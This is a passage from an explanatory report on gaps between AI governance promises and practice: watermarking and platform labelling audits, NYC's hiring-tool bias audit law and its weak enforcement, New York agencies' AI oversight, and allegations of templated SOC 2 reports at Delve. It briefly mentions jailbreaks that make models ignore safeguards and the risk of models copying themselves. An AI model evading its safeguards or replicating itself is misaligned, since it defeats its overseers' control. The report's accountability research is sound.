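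The scorers were strict in some places and lenient in others. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but got no point for them because it did not say whether they covered misuse, societal risks and national security. Meta's partnerships with two child-safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They chose to credit any constructive step, regardless of what else a company was doing.

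Some companies judged themselves more favourably than Wang and colleagues did. Meta claimed to have met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models, but the researchers counted only information that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited a programme that pays outsiders for finding security flaws, but did not say whether it covered AI systems. The researchers were more impressed by a web page where Anthropic lists its commitments, including those that companies later made in Seoul, beside the actions it says it took.

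A yes-or-no score also doesn't measure how well a company met a commitment. A year after the first signing, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* quoted independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman as saying that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. For example, the reward programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. All three companies later earned the point for including AI in a reward programme.

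Transformer also reported that OpenAI's programme excluded issues with its models, while Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI credit for covering them. Either the programme changed or the two sources interpreted it differently. Transformer asked Meta why it did not appear to test whether its models could copy themselves, a risk named in the commitments. A spokesperson confirmed that Meta had no specific test for this, but said it did assess autonomous hacking abilities, which could be seen as a precursor.

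Even an accurate score would not show that the pledges changed companies' behaviour. Adobe, for instance, had been working on records of origin since 2019. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report within about six months of signing, partly so that outsiders can tell what they did differently.

### An election pledge that outsiders could not verify

In February 2024, 27 AI companies and social media platforms signed the AI Elections Accord at a security conference in Munich. The accord also had eight parts, including promises to develop watermarks and similar tools, detect and label deceptive election content, and be open with the public about their work. The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) assessed the results a year later.

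The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, looked at three occasions when companies could report progress. Senator Mark Warner wrote to them in May 2024, they could submit updates to the accord's website that September, and the Brennan Center sent its own request in December. Warner heard from 85% of the signatories. Fewer than half submitted an update to the website, and only 12 of the 27 answered the Brennan Center. On average, companies addressed about two thirds of the eight commitments across the three occasions.

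The Brennan Center accepted these reports without checking them. It rated each commitment as met "per self-report", partly met, or "failure to report/no progress". The last category covers both companies that did nothing and companies that did a lot but didn't report it. For example, Amazon described its detection work and content rules to Warner, and the Brennan Center's scoring sheets list both commitments as met. Amazon left both out of its December reply, and the sheets list both as not met for that round. The final rating took the best of the three rounds, so Amazon was still rated as meeting both, but a company that had sent only the December reply would have failed on both.

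The reports also varied widely in detail. Google described specific spending, including €25 million for a fact-checking fund. X wrote that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation, without saying what they did. The Brennan Center complained mainly that outsiders often could not verify even the detailed reports, because the accord set no common measures and gave nobody the right to audit. The center proposed that signatories pay into a shared fund for independent audits.

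### Looking for marks in 50 image generators

Marking AI-generated content is one of the few promises in either pledge that outsiders can test without a company's permission. A developer can put a visible logo or notice on an image, or write a note into its metadata, the text stored in the file alongside the picture, though this is easy to remove. Many companies use Content Credentials, a type of metadata note with a cryptographic signature that lets others check who wrote it. The standard comes from C2PA, an industry coalition. A developer can also make small changes to the pixels that people cannot see but the right software can detect.

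Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, tested 50 popular image generators. Ten came from companies that run their own models, 30 from the top results in Google Search and Apple's App Store, and ten from Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The researchers asked each system for a picture of a PhD student and for a deepfake of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. If a system refused the second request, they asked for a fake flood in Maastricht. They saved the images as an ordinary user would, read the metadata and ran publicly available watermark detectors. They also searched each system's documentation and, where they could, its code.

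The study found some form of machine-readable mark in 19 of the 50 systems (38%), though five of those marked only some of their images. Nine systems added a visible mark, but users of five of them could avoid it, usually by ticking a box or paying. The other four, 8% of the 50, always labelled deepfakes visibly.

These figures may be slightly too high or too low. The researchers could count a system as marking its images if its documentation said so, even if they detected nothing, so the test was not entirely independent of what companies wrote. They also could not have found an undisclosed watermark if its owner kept the detector private. The systems were not breaking European law, because when the study appeared, the EU AI Act's requirement for such marks was not due to apply until August 2026.

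The 38% also doesn't measure how well the White House signatories did, since most of their products were not in the sample. The sample did include OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Adobe's Firefly, Stability AI's DreamStudio and Microsoft's Bing Image Creator, and all five marked their images. Most of the unmarked images came from smaller providers that had made no pledge to the White House. Large developers may have their own reasons to use marks, since models tend to get worse when they train on AI-generated material, and marks help developers filter it out.

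The marks did not reliably carry over when other people used the same models. Rijsbosch and colleagues found an invisible watermark in DreamStudio's images, but none in images they generated on Hugging Face with three versions of Stable Diffusion, the model family behind DreamStudio. They also detected no watermark in images from many apps built on Stability AI's models.

### Posting AI images to see who labels them

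Users can learn from a machine-readable mark that an image is AI-generated only if the platform where it appears detects the mark and shows a label. Meta, Google, LinkedIn and others promised during 2024 to help users recognise AI content, and the news outlet Indicator tested in October 2025 whether platforms were labelling it. Over three weeks, Indicator published 516 posts containing AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169, about a third. Pinterest labelled the largest share, 55%. TikTok labelled only videos from its own AI tool, while Google and Meta regularly missed content made with their own tools.

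Meta, Pinterest and TikTok declined to comment on the record but did not dispute the findings, and said that labelling was a work in progress. Google, LinkedIn and OpenAI did not respond. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helps lead the work on Content Credentials, said that many platforms read the data but sometimes use it only internally. The Washington Post got a similar result that year when it uploaded an AI-generated video. According to a copy of its article in the AI Incident Database, no platform it tested kept the Content Credentials, and only YouTube disclosed anything, in a description viewers had to click to see.

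Indicator repeated its audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports that LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October. Some of the improvement may be due to Google's image and video tools, which had begun attaching Content Credentials more consistently. That would raise the labelling rate of any platform that reads them, even if the platform had changed nothing.

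### The same promise measured twice

The table lists the eight signatories whose flagship models or systems produce images or audio. The last column covers the later promises to label posts, which are separate from the White House pledge.

| Company | Points for marking content, out of 4 (Wang and colleagues) | Its image generator in 2025 (Rijsbosch and colleagues) | Share of AI content its platform labelled, March 2026 (Indicator) |
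|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe | 4 | Marked | – |
| Amazon | 4 | Not tested | – |
| Apple | 0 | Not tested | – |
| Google | 4 | Marked | YouTube: about 50% |
| Meta | 4 | Not tested | Instagram: 14% |
| Microsoft | 4 | Marked | LinkedIn: 67% |
| OpenAI | 4 | Marked | – |
| Stability AI | 3 | Marked | – |

The two methods agree where both checked whether a company marks its own images. This gives some support to disclosure-based scoring, at least for a feature that companies are happy to advertise and outsiders can easily check. It is little evidence that such scoring works for model weights, where neither condition holds.

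The gap between marking AI-generated content and showing viewers a label is widest at Meta. Meta earned its four points for measures such as a watermark for AI-generated speech and visible indicators on realistic images. Its image tool records in the metadata that an image is AI-generated, using a field defined by the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. But LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube do not appear to check that field, according to the IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media*. A Meta AI image posted on LinkedIn therefore appears without a label, although LinkedIn labels many other AI images.

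The fifth commitment was meant to let users tell whether content is AI-generated. Companies have largely carried out the marking, but users often still cannot tell, which is means-ends decoupling. Reading the companies' documents would not have revealed this, because each document describes one company's part of the process and the failure occurs between those parts. A test could reveal it, because the tester starts with a generated image and checks what a user sees at the end.

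Tests like Indicator's also have limits. When a post is unlabelled, the tester cannot tell whether the mark was missing, lost during upload, ignored, or read but not displayed. The percentages also depend on which tools the tester used, since a platform that looks only for Content Credentials will do worse on a batch with more images from Meta AI. The audits used well-known tools from companies that had promised to mark their output. Someone who wants to deceive people can choose a tool that adds no mark, so even a platform that labelled every test image could miss the most harmful ones. Outsiders cannot run a comparable test of promises about a company's internal systems, such as who can reach its model weights, unless the company gives them access.

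The fifth commitment also included tools for checking where content came from. Wang and colleagues gave 15 of the 16 signatories the point for this, eight of them by default. In August 2026, Indicator looked for such detectors at 13 companies, a group that may not match the signatories. It found detectors at six companies and fooled all but one of them. Wang and colleagues' criterion required only that a company had developed a tool, so a detector that is easy to fool would still earn the point.

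## New York's AI rules under the state auditor

Companies can keep outsiders away from their internal systems, but in 2021 New York City passed a law requiring them to have their hiring software tested and to publish the results. The New York State Comptroller, an elected official who audits public bodies, later examined how well the city enforced the law. His office has also audited the AI that state and city agencies use, which makes New York a good place to look for decoupling in organisations that earn no profit.

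### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* regulates "automated employment decision tools". These are programs that use machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to score, rank, categorize or make recommendations about job applicants or employees seeking promotion. A program that screens CVs counts even if a person makes the final choice.

The law applies only if the tool "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, such as a recruiter's opinion. For example, the law covers a firm that ranks applicants 50% on a software score, 30% on experience and 20% on an interview. Another firm could use the same software and fall outside the law by giving the score and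 the interview 40% each, as long as the score never overrules anyone.

Before using a covered tool, an employer must have an independent auditor test it for bias, and repeat the audit every year. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website, including the results, the source of the data and the date it began using the tool. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will do so and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. This notice can be a general one on the employer's website, and must explain how to request a different selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one.

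The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since 5 July 2023, according to its *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*.

The law sets no minimum result. An employer whose audit reveals a large gap between groups can comply by posting it, although other discrimination laws still apply. (California's SB 53, by contrast, requires large AI developers both to publish a safety framework and to follow it.)

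### Working out an impact ratio

The main figure in a bias audit is the impact ratio. The auditor first works out each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants that the tool moves forward, and then compares it with the highest rate:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose a hotel's software screens 100 men and 100 women for kitchen jobs and selects 60 of the men and 30 of the women. The selection rates are 60% and 30%, so the impact ratio for women is 30 ÷ 60 = 0.5. The auditor also calculates impact ratios for each racial and ethnic group, and for each combination of sex and race. If the tool produces scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants instead of the selection rate.

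American employers pay attention to ratios below 0.8 because of the "four-fifths rule", a convention in federal discrimination law. Such a ratio suggests that a selection method may be putting a group at a disadvantage and deserves a closer look. The ratio alone cannot prove discrimination or rule it out.

The city's rules include a hypothetical audit of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". In it, 75% of Hispanic men but 25% of Asian women score above the median, a ratio of 0.33. An employer could post that ratio and keep using the tool without breaching Local Law 144. The example includes only 16 Hispanic men and 12 Asian women, so a few different scores would change the ratio a lot. Partly for this reason, auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

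### What a posted ratio leaves out

The hotel also uses its software to fill reception jobs, where it favours women:

| Job | Men selected | Women selected | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.50 (women) |
| Reception | 30 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.50 (men) |
| Both together | 90 of 200 | 90 of 200 | 1.00 |

The rules do not require a separate ratio for each job, so the hotel could post a perfect 1.00. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports on a Stanford study which found that real tools can pass bias audits while still discriminating by race and role. Employers that use the same tool may also share one audit based on their combined data, as long as each employer already using the tool contributes its own data. The ratio on a hotel's website may therefore describe mostly other companies' applicants.

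Using the median causes a different problem, because the impact ratio can miss disparities among the highest scorers. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio is 1.00, even though no woman gets an interview if men have all of the 20 highest scores and the employer interviews only those 20 people.

A ratio also doesn't measure how well the tool works. Software that picked applicants at random would score close to 1.00 if the groups were large. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, writes that the question for any screening device under civil rights law is whether it measures what the job requires. Burrows used to chair the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that handles job discrimination. An auditor can complete a Local Law 144 audit without examining that question, or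 age and disability, which the required ratios do not cover.

The auditor decides much of the method. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules do not specify how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. An audit can exclude data from certain periods, as long as the summary discloses this. An applicant who finds a low ratio cannot compare it with the record of the employer's human recruiters, because no law requires employers to report how biased those recruiters are.

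### 391 employers and 18 audits

Four months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues (*Null Compliance*, 2024) checked how many employers had posted anything. They had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers, and the employers' pages on two job sites, for up to 30 minutes per employer, as a determined job seeker might. The sample was mostly companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about employers such as shops and warehouses.

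The students' searches and a follow-up survey of employers turned up 18 employers with a posted audit (5%) and 13 with a notice to applicants (3%). Only 11 had both. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The documents were hard to find. Even students trained to look for them clicked through 17 to 19 pages on average and often gave up without finding anything.

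Wright and colleagues could not tell how many of the employers on whose websites the students found nothing were breaking the law. Such an employer might not use this kind of tool, or might have decided that its tool falls outside the law. It might send its notices by email, which the students would not have seen because they did not apply for jobs. It might also have never heard of the law, be waiting for an auditor, have posted its audit in an obscure place, or have an audit it has not published. Some of these possibilities are lawful and others are violations. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Outsiders can count the employers that visibly comply but not those that break the law, because they do not know which employers the law covers.

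The audits that employers posted showed better results than auditors' accounts of the market would suggest. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the posted reports were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, possibly most, fall below that threshold. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. One employer had posted an audit with ratios below 0.8 and taken it down before the study began, though it may have stopped using the tool.

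Hiding a bad audit can make financial sense for a company. Wright and colleagues put the maximum city fine at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a federal discrimination case can cost much more. A low ratio on the company's own website would be useful evidence in such a case. The incentive to hide an audit may have weakened since 2024 because, as Burrows describes, the Trump administration has attacked the legal doctrine behind such cases, but applicants can still sue.

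### Declaring oneself outside the rule

Employers decide for themselves whether Local Law 144 covers them, and the law gives applicants no formal way to challenge the decision. When Consumer Reports wrote to the employers for the *Null Compliance* study, 26 replied and 23 said the law did not apply. One employer in the study posted a bias audit but argued in a long disclaimer before it that its tool was not an automated employment decision tool.

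Some employers leave the law's scope by changing how they hire. One told the researchers that it used hiring tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. Another might give the software's score less weight, which is arguably what the city wanted. But an employer could also write "40% score, 40% interview" into its hiring policy while its busy recruiters just follow the score. That would be policy-practice decoupling, and outsiders couldn't tell it from a real change because there would be no audit or notice in either case.

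Wright and colleagues recommend that the rules cover any tool that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result. They also suggest collecting audits centrally in a standard format. An outsider could then look for a missing audit without knowing how much a recruiter relies on the software. The drawback is that employers that barely use their tools would also have to pay for audits.

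### How the city checked 32 companies

The Comptroller's auditors could learn more than the students because they could question the enforcing agency and read its records. They examined DCWP's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and published their report that December, calling the enforcement "ineffective". According to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the auditors interviewed staff at DCWP and two other city bodies, reviewed policies and complaint records, and made test calls to 311, the city's information line. They also rechecked DCWP's review of 32 companies.

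DCWP had found one problem among the 32 companies. The state auditors found at least 17 potential violations, concerning the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the bias auditors, the data and methods, and the way companies posted the results. One company may account for several violations, so the count does not mean that half the companies broke the law, and nobody has fully investigated the violations. Even so, a few borderline cases cannot explain the difference between one and 17.

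DCWP took the 32 companies from Cornell and American Civil Liberties Union lists of employers with published audits. Its review could therefore find flaws in a posted audit but could not find an employer that used a covered tool without posting one. The courts Edelman studied had a similar weakness because they looked at the structures employers chose to show them.

The agency also had help that it did not use. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), DCWP had a formal "Enforcement Workbook" for judging possible violations but did not follow it in these reviews. Nor did it consult the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, which has technical staff. An enforcement procedure that the enforcers leave on the shelf is policy-practice decoupling too, this time inside the regulator. (DLA Piper advises employers on compliance,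 and Timko and Schmidt's firm sells help with bias audits, so both have some reason to stress the risk of enforcement.)

DCWP mostly waited for complaints, but three quarters of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools never reached it. Information line staff often sent callers to other agencies, and told one to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. Most of the test calls were not recorded as complaints about hiring tools.

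In June 2025, DCWP's commissioner told the City Council that the agency had not received many complaints about the law (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The low number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance, because applicants who receive no notice usually don't know that software rejected them. If they do find out and call the city, their complaints may well go to the wrong office.

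### The agency's reply and enforcement since

Mayuga acknowledged that DCWP was not an expert in AI or discrimination, and that the administration that passed the law had given it no new resources to make up for this. She described its approach as "education-first". The lack of expertise and resources is a fair defence of the staff, but it also means that the city promised applicants protection without funding anyone to provide it.

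In its reply to the Comptroller, DCWP said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, more use of the technology office's expertise, and interviews and demonstrations of hiring tools. However, it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, or to investigate fully the potential violations the auditors had found. Wright and colleagues had believed that the law did not let DCWP look for violations on its own initiative. The Comptroller's office concluded that it does, but that DCWP rarely did so.

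Sam Levine, who ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, became DCWP's commissioner in early 2026, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani has expanded the agency's budget and staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) expects more aggressive enforcement and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. Levine's strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. A bill from May 2026, summarised in intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026), would create an AI oversight office inside DCWP with an online portal for consumer complaints. DCWP is now better able to enforce Local Law 144 and seems more willing to, but these changes do not show that it has fined any employer under the law.

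### The state's own AI

NYPPL's *New York State's Comptroller Thomas P. DiNapoli issues the second in a series* (2025) reproduces the comptroller's account of an audit of how four state agencies govern their use of AI. In January 2024, the state's technology office issued an eight-page AI policy that required agencies to assess the risks of their systems and keep them under human oversight. The policy contained two sentences on managing bias and referred agencies to federal guidelines for detailed guidance on how to carry out its requirements. The technology office had no inventory of the state's AI systems and no way to check whether agencies did their risk assessments.

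The Office for the Aging gives lonely older people a voice-activated companion that starts conversations and remembers what they say. The AI policy applied to the device, but the office was unsure whether it did. Officials said the vendor was responsible for making sure the device's answers were accurate and appropriate, but the contract did not assign it that responsibility, and the office did not check the answers. Only the user oversaw the device. The office's satisfaction surveys reported a 95% reduction in loneliness among users, but this is not evidence that the device gives safe answers to questions about medication, for example.

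The prison department uses AI to monitor prisoners' phone calls. Its vendor told the auditors how it reduces bias, but nobody could tell whether this worked because the department did not measure the system's error rates. If the software wrongly flags a call, the prisoner could face further investigation. The contract did not address this risk, although it forbade the vendor from using or sharing the department's information without permission.

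The Department of Motor Vehicles had the most developed rules of the four, including an AI committee and its own definition of AI. It exempted its facial recognition software from its AI oversight by saying the software was not AI, although the state's definition explicitly includes systems that make recommendations based on information from images. The department had not consulted the technology office about the exemption. An employer can avoid rules on hiring software in the same way, by deciding that its software is not covered, but the department had no profit motive for doing so.

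The Department of Transportation used a system that, according to its vendor, included AI for other customers but not for the department. The auditors did not have enough information to determine whether this was true.

None of the four agencies had periodically reviewed its AI systems for accuracy, reliability and bias. Only the Department of Motor Vehicles had a policy requiring such reviews, so it is the clearest case of policy-practice decoupling. It also had the best policies of the four, so scoring the agencies by their documents would rank it first even though it had not done the reviews its policy required.

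Some of the rest may have been delay. According to GovTech, the audit covered January 2019 to November 2024, and the state policy was only about ten months old when that period ended. Three of the agencies broadly accepted the recommendations and said they would create rules for governing AI. The Department of Motor Vehicles disputed most of the findings but agreed with the recommendations. DiNapoli was preparing a bill to require regular independent audits of state agencies' AI, so he had an interest in showing that such audits were needed.

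### New York City three years later

DiNapoli's office audited New York City's use of AI in 2023 and found that agencies had to report some of their AI tools each year but had no rules for using them. In a follow-up published in August 2026, the office found that the city had "partially implemented" all three original recommendations, Smart Cities Dive reports.

The city had defined AI, published preliminary guidance on generative AI, set up a steering committee and begun to develop a risk assessment. It had not yet decided what a tool must do to win approval, or created procedures for checking data quality and monitoring accuracy and bias. Much of the work had reached scaffolding, one of the five stages set out earlier. The city had a committee and a draft process, but an inaccurate tool could still go into use.

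Risk assessments were partly voluntary, and the city relied on agencies to report their own tools, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026). The city's spokesperson replied that its latest annual report listed a record number of algorithmic tools. A longer list might mean that agencies are reporting more honestly or only using more AI, and residents can't learn from it whether anyone has tested the tools.

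The City Council had meanwhile ordered the creation of an Office of Algorithmic Accountability by June 2026 to assess agencies' tools and take complaints from the public. City Hall said during the summer that the budget included six positions for the office, but by late August it had announced nothing further about the office's work. Since the office is funded and only a few months late, this still looks like a delay. The city also made some progress on monitoring accuracy between the two audits, but it is harder to excuse that this work was still incomplete after three years.

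### Decoupling without a profit motive

Commercial pressure explains much of what the ethics workers at technology companies described, but similar gaps between policy and practice appeared at New York's agencies, which had no investors or product launches. This is consistent with Meyer and Rowan's theory, which drew heavily on schools and hospitals.

One cause was that each body trusted another to check. The state technology office left risk assessments to the agencies. The Office for the Aging left accuracy to its vendor, and the prison department accepted its vendor's explanation about bias. DCWP relied on applicants to notice violations. These arrangements are reasonable if the other party does its part, but nobody confirmed that it did. Money still mattered, since the vendors were selling products and DCWP lacked funds for its new duties. Public agencies can also benefit from looking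 responsible, even without financial gain.

North Carolina shows a pattern similar to New York's. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) examines how the state governs its own AI, based on interviews with nine members of a state advisory council and 49 policy documents from 19 states. It found that rules for making AI systems visible to the state were already in effect, while ways for a person to challenge an AI-assisted decision were still advisory. State agencies are supposed to notify people whom AI may affect, but the document containing that instruction states that it creates no enforceable right. Gaikwad and colleagues warn that inventories and public plans may win trust before the protections exist, though they did not observe this and present it as a risk to test.

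They also cite a review of public records that could confirm agencies had carried out 45 federal AI requirements in fewer than 40% of cases. As with the White House pledges, agencies may have met some of the rest without publishing evidence. North Carolina's progress is easier to check because its plan, published in July 2026, gives each recommendation an owner and a date. The steps that would protect people from errors by the state's own systems are due in 2026 and 2027.

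## Security certificates and the Delve allegations

New York's prison department accepted its vendor's explanation of how the vendor's software reduced bias. A business buying software can ask for firmer evidence, such as a report in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on the vendor's security. That opinion is worth little unless the accountant has tested the vendor's controls. Delve helped start-ups get these reports, and its customers included well-known AI start-ups such as Lovable. In March 2026 an anonymous writer alleged that Delve had been writing the accountants' conclusions in advance, which Delve denies.

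### What a SOC 2 report covers

In the United States, the usual report of this kind is SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2). The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the standards for it. Only licensed accountants may carry out the examination, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick-turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*. The result is an accountant's opinion on a company's controls over customer data, though people often call it a certificate.

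The accountant judges those controls against the Trust Services Criteria, which fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the company chooses whether to add the others. The criteria set objectives, and the company decides how to meet them. One objective is to disable logins that are no longer valid. One company might use software that closes an account on the day its owner leaves, while another has a manager check a list every three months. Two companies with clean reports can therefore have quite different protections.

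A Type I report assesses the design of the controls on a single date. A Type II report covers a period, often three to twelve months, and also assesses operating effectiveness, meaning whether the controls worked throughout. Suppose that on 1 March a company sets up a sensible procedure for closing old accounts, then forgets about it. A Type I report dated 2 March could be favourable and correct, but a Type II report for March to August should reveal that nobody followed the procedure.

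Type II reports also list the auditor's test of each control and the result. Auditors call a failure an exception and can still give a favourable opinion if the exceptions are minor. A careful customer therefore reads the test results as well as the opinion.

### One control from policy to opinion

Imagine a start-up whose policy requires the head of engineering to review, every quarter, who can open the customer database. In May a contractor leaves and nobody closes his account. The next review should catch this. But ready-made text can take the place of real work at each step on the way to the auditor's opinion:

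| Step | What happens if the control works | What a template can supply instead |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | The start-up decides who reviews which systems, and when | A standard sentence about quarterly reviews |
| Review | The head of engineering checks the current list of accounts and closes the contractor's | A completed form recording that nothing needed to change |
| Company's description of its system | Staff describe how they actually manage access | A paragraph shared with other companies, with the name changed |
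| Auditor's test | The auditor compares the database's accounts with personnel records | A test and a result of "no exceptions noted", both written in advance |
| Opinion | The auditor weighs all the results and signs | A favourable opinion that needs only a signature |

The standard sentence in the first row does no harm if the start-up then does what it describes. The form in the second row replaces the control itself, so the contractor can still open the database. This is much like the responsible-AI templates that one team completed afterwards to satisfy clients. The items in the last two rows replace the check that should have revealed the problem.

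A pre-filled form looks the same as an honest form from a quarter in which nobody left, so the auditor needs other evidence. An auditor who takes the list of accounts directly from the database and compares it with payroll's list of leavers could find the contractor in minutes. *SOC Compliance Tools Under Scrutiny* (2026), by the accounting firm AAFCPAs, similarly describes a good examination as one that traces controls back to the source systems. Auditors usually test samples, though, so they might still miss a single account. A short reporting period weakens the evidence further. Three months contain only one quarterly review, from which a customer can learn very little about whether the company does them regularly.

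### The leaked reports

Delve, founded in 2023 by two MIT dropouts, promised to use AI to get companies through security audits in days rather than months. It was valued at $300 million, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. In December 2025 customers received an anonymous email warning them that a Delve spreadsheet, with links to their draft audit reports, was open to the public.

The detailed accusation followed in March, when DeepDelver (2026) analysed 575 leaked files in *Delve - Fake Compliance as a Service* and posted copies of them. The pseudonymous writer claims to work for a company that used Delve and to have investigated with people at other customers. Readers can check the counts of repeated text against the files, but they have to take the writer's account of using Delve on trust.

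Of the 575 files, 494 were SOC 2 reports, and 493 of those contained the same sentence about security software on employees' devices. This count is the basis for the widely repeated claim that 493 of 494 reports were nearly identical. A shared sentence is weak evidence on its own, since companies with similar controls may describe them in similar words. But DeepDelver also found that customers supplied only a signature, a few paragraphs about the company, a network diagram and an organisation chart, and that the rest came from a template.

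The test results are harder to explain. The files included 259 Type II reports, and in every one the auditor's results stated that the same four controls could not be tested. Incident response was untestable "because there no security incidents reported", with the same word missing each time. The deletion of departing customers' data was untestable because no customer had departed. Suppose that 99% of start-ups really do keep every customer over a three-month period, which seems generous. If the companies were independent of each other, the chance that all 259 did so would be

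0.99²⁵⁹ ≈ 0.07

or about 7%. At 95% it would be roughly two in a million. The sentence is almost certainly template text and not 259 separate findings. Another of the four controls was having insurance against cyber incidents, which the reports treated as untestable because no incident had occurred. An auditor could have tested it by asking to see the insurance policy.

Some drafts already contained the tests, the results and a favourable opinion before the customer had filled in its own sections. This text could have been an innocent placeholder for the auditor to correct after testing, so DeepDelver compared drafts with the final reports and found that the only change was the auditor's signature. That comparison is the most damaging evidence in the post, but the post shows it for only two companies while asserting that it holds for all the others. An auditor could also have tested everything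 and found no reason to change the text. The auditors' working papers would show whether that happened, but they are not public.

DeepDelver's account of being a Delve customer also implicates the writer's own employer. The company knowingly adopted Delve's standard policies, which described security measures it did not have, because correcting them would have taken about a week. It later sent prospective customers false answers based on those policies. Some of these customers never opened the audit report. Others asked for proof, such as the results of a penetration test (a simulated attack) that had never taken place, and the company lost several deals. If this account is true, Delve made decoupling easy and the customer chose it.

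### Delve's reply

In its first reply, *Response to Misleading Claims*, Delve said that it does not issue audit reports. It said it gives auditors access to the evidence and customers a draft to edit, and that licensed auditors then test the controls independently and issue the final report. Delve described its policies, forms and board minutes as "starting points only" and said that customers are responsible for reviewing, changing and finalising them. It added that similar wording is normal because many companies adopt the same set of controls, and that the report templates came from the auditors.

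Shared controls explain why the reports have the same structure and much of the same text, but not why 259 companies had the same test results. The argument about starting points is stronger, because a company that signs minutes of a board meeting it never held can hardly blame the software alone. But that argument covers only the material that customers finalise, which should not include an auditor's conclusions.

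Delve's tone changed in April, when its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, apologised to customers for the inconvenience and wrote in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* that the company had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve was dropping some audit firms, offering free repeat audits and penetration tests, and halting any automation that involved the auditors' work. Kaushik did not admit to faking anything, and alleged that an attacker had bought Delve's service under false pretences, stolen internal data and used it for a smear campaign based partly on fabricated claims. By then the start-up investor Y Combinator had removed Delve from its programme, which Delve's other founder called "parting ways", according to The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper.

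The accuser may well have had bad motives or broken the law to get the files. Either would be a reason to doubt the claims that rest on the accuser's word, but would have little bearing on the text of the reports. Kaushik himself identified the spreadsheet as Delve's record of audits.

### The attack on LiteLLM and the lawsuits

Also in March 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM, an open-source tool that connects software to many language models. Delve had handled certifications for BerriAI, which makes LiteLLM. The attack spread to users of the tool, including Mercor, a start-up that supplies training data to AI developers. OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026) puts the number of affected firms in the thousands.

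The attack does not prove that Delve's certifications were worthless. A SOC 2 report gives reasonable assurance about particular controls, and companies with excellent auditors still suffer breaches. Mercor was also exposed through a supplier's software, and its own controls might not have stopped that. To blame the certification, someone would have to show that BerriAI's report listed a relevant control as working, such as a limit on who can publish a new version of LiteLLM. They would also have to show that the control was not working and that it would have stopped the attackers. Public accounts of the attack establish none of this. Infinity Compliance reports that it was unclear how the hackers who claimed responsibility had obtained Mercor's data, and that LiteLLM has since moved its certifications to Vanta, a competitor of Delve.

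Several people whose data Mercor held have sued. A complaint filed on 1 April names only Mercor, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki. Another also names BerriAI and Delve and refers to a whistleblower's claims about Delve, according to a Business Insider article reposted by Corrmag. A class action naming Delve was filed on 21 April in the federal court for Northern California, according to *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, a blog post by WeMoral, which sells whistleblowing software. As of early December 2026, no judgment or regulator's finding on the allegations against Delve was publicly known.

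### How the accounting profession responded

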